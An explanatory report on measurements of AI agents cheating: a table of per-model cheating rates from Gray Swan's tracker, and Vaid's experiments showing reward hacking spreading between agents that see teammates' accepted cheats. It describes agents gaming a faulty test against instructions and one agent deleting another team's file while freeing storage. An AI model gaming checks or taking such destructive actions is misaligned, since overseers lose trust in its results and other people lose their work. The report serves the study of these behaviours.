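The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Each of 20 models attempts 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

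The rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash below come from a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance. It shows that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in current models, but it doesn't show which differences in training are responsible. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

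### Cheating that spreads between agents

Gray Swan's figure is an average for each model, but an agent's behavior can also depend on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote programs for problems with one faulty test, which rejected every correct program. They could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could either submit a correct program and fail or report the fault.

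In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' programs, labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by an AI that rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

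Vaid traced the surprising 33% to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

These experiments changed only the text the agents saw and did not train their models. A false acceptance can therefore spread as soon as other agents see it. Agents probably copied the cheat partly because the label made it seem allowed, since the same cheat spread less when it was labeled as rejected. But many agents copied rejected cheats too, perhaps because the record still showed them something that passed the test.

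Cheating partly carried over to new work. Some agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty team record. Of those that could see a teammate's accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared.

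Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbors' programs without any labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings from honest agents sometimes reduced cheating a lot. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings. But when the cheat was already labeled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

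Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so these rates don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use.
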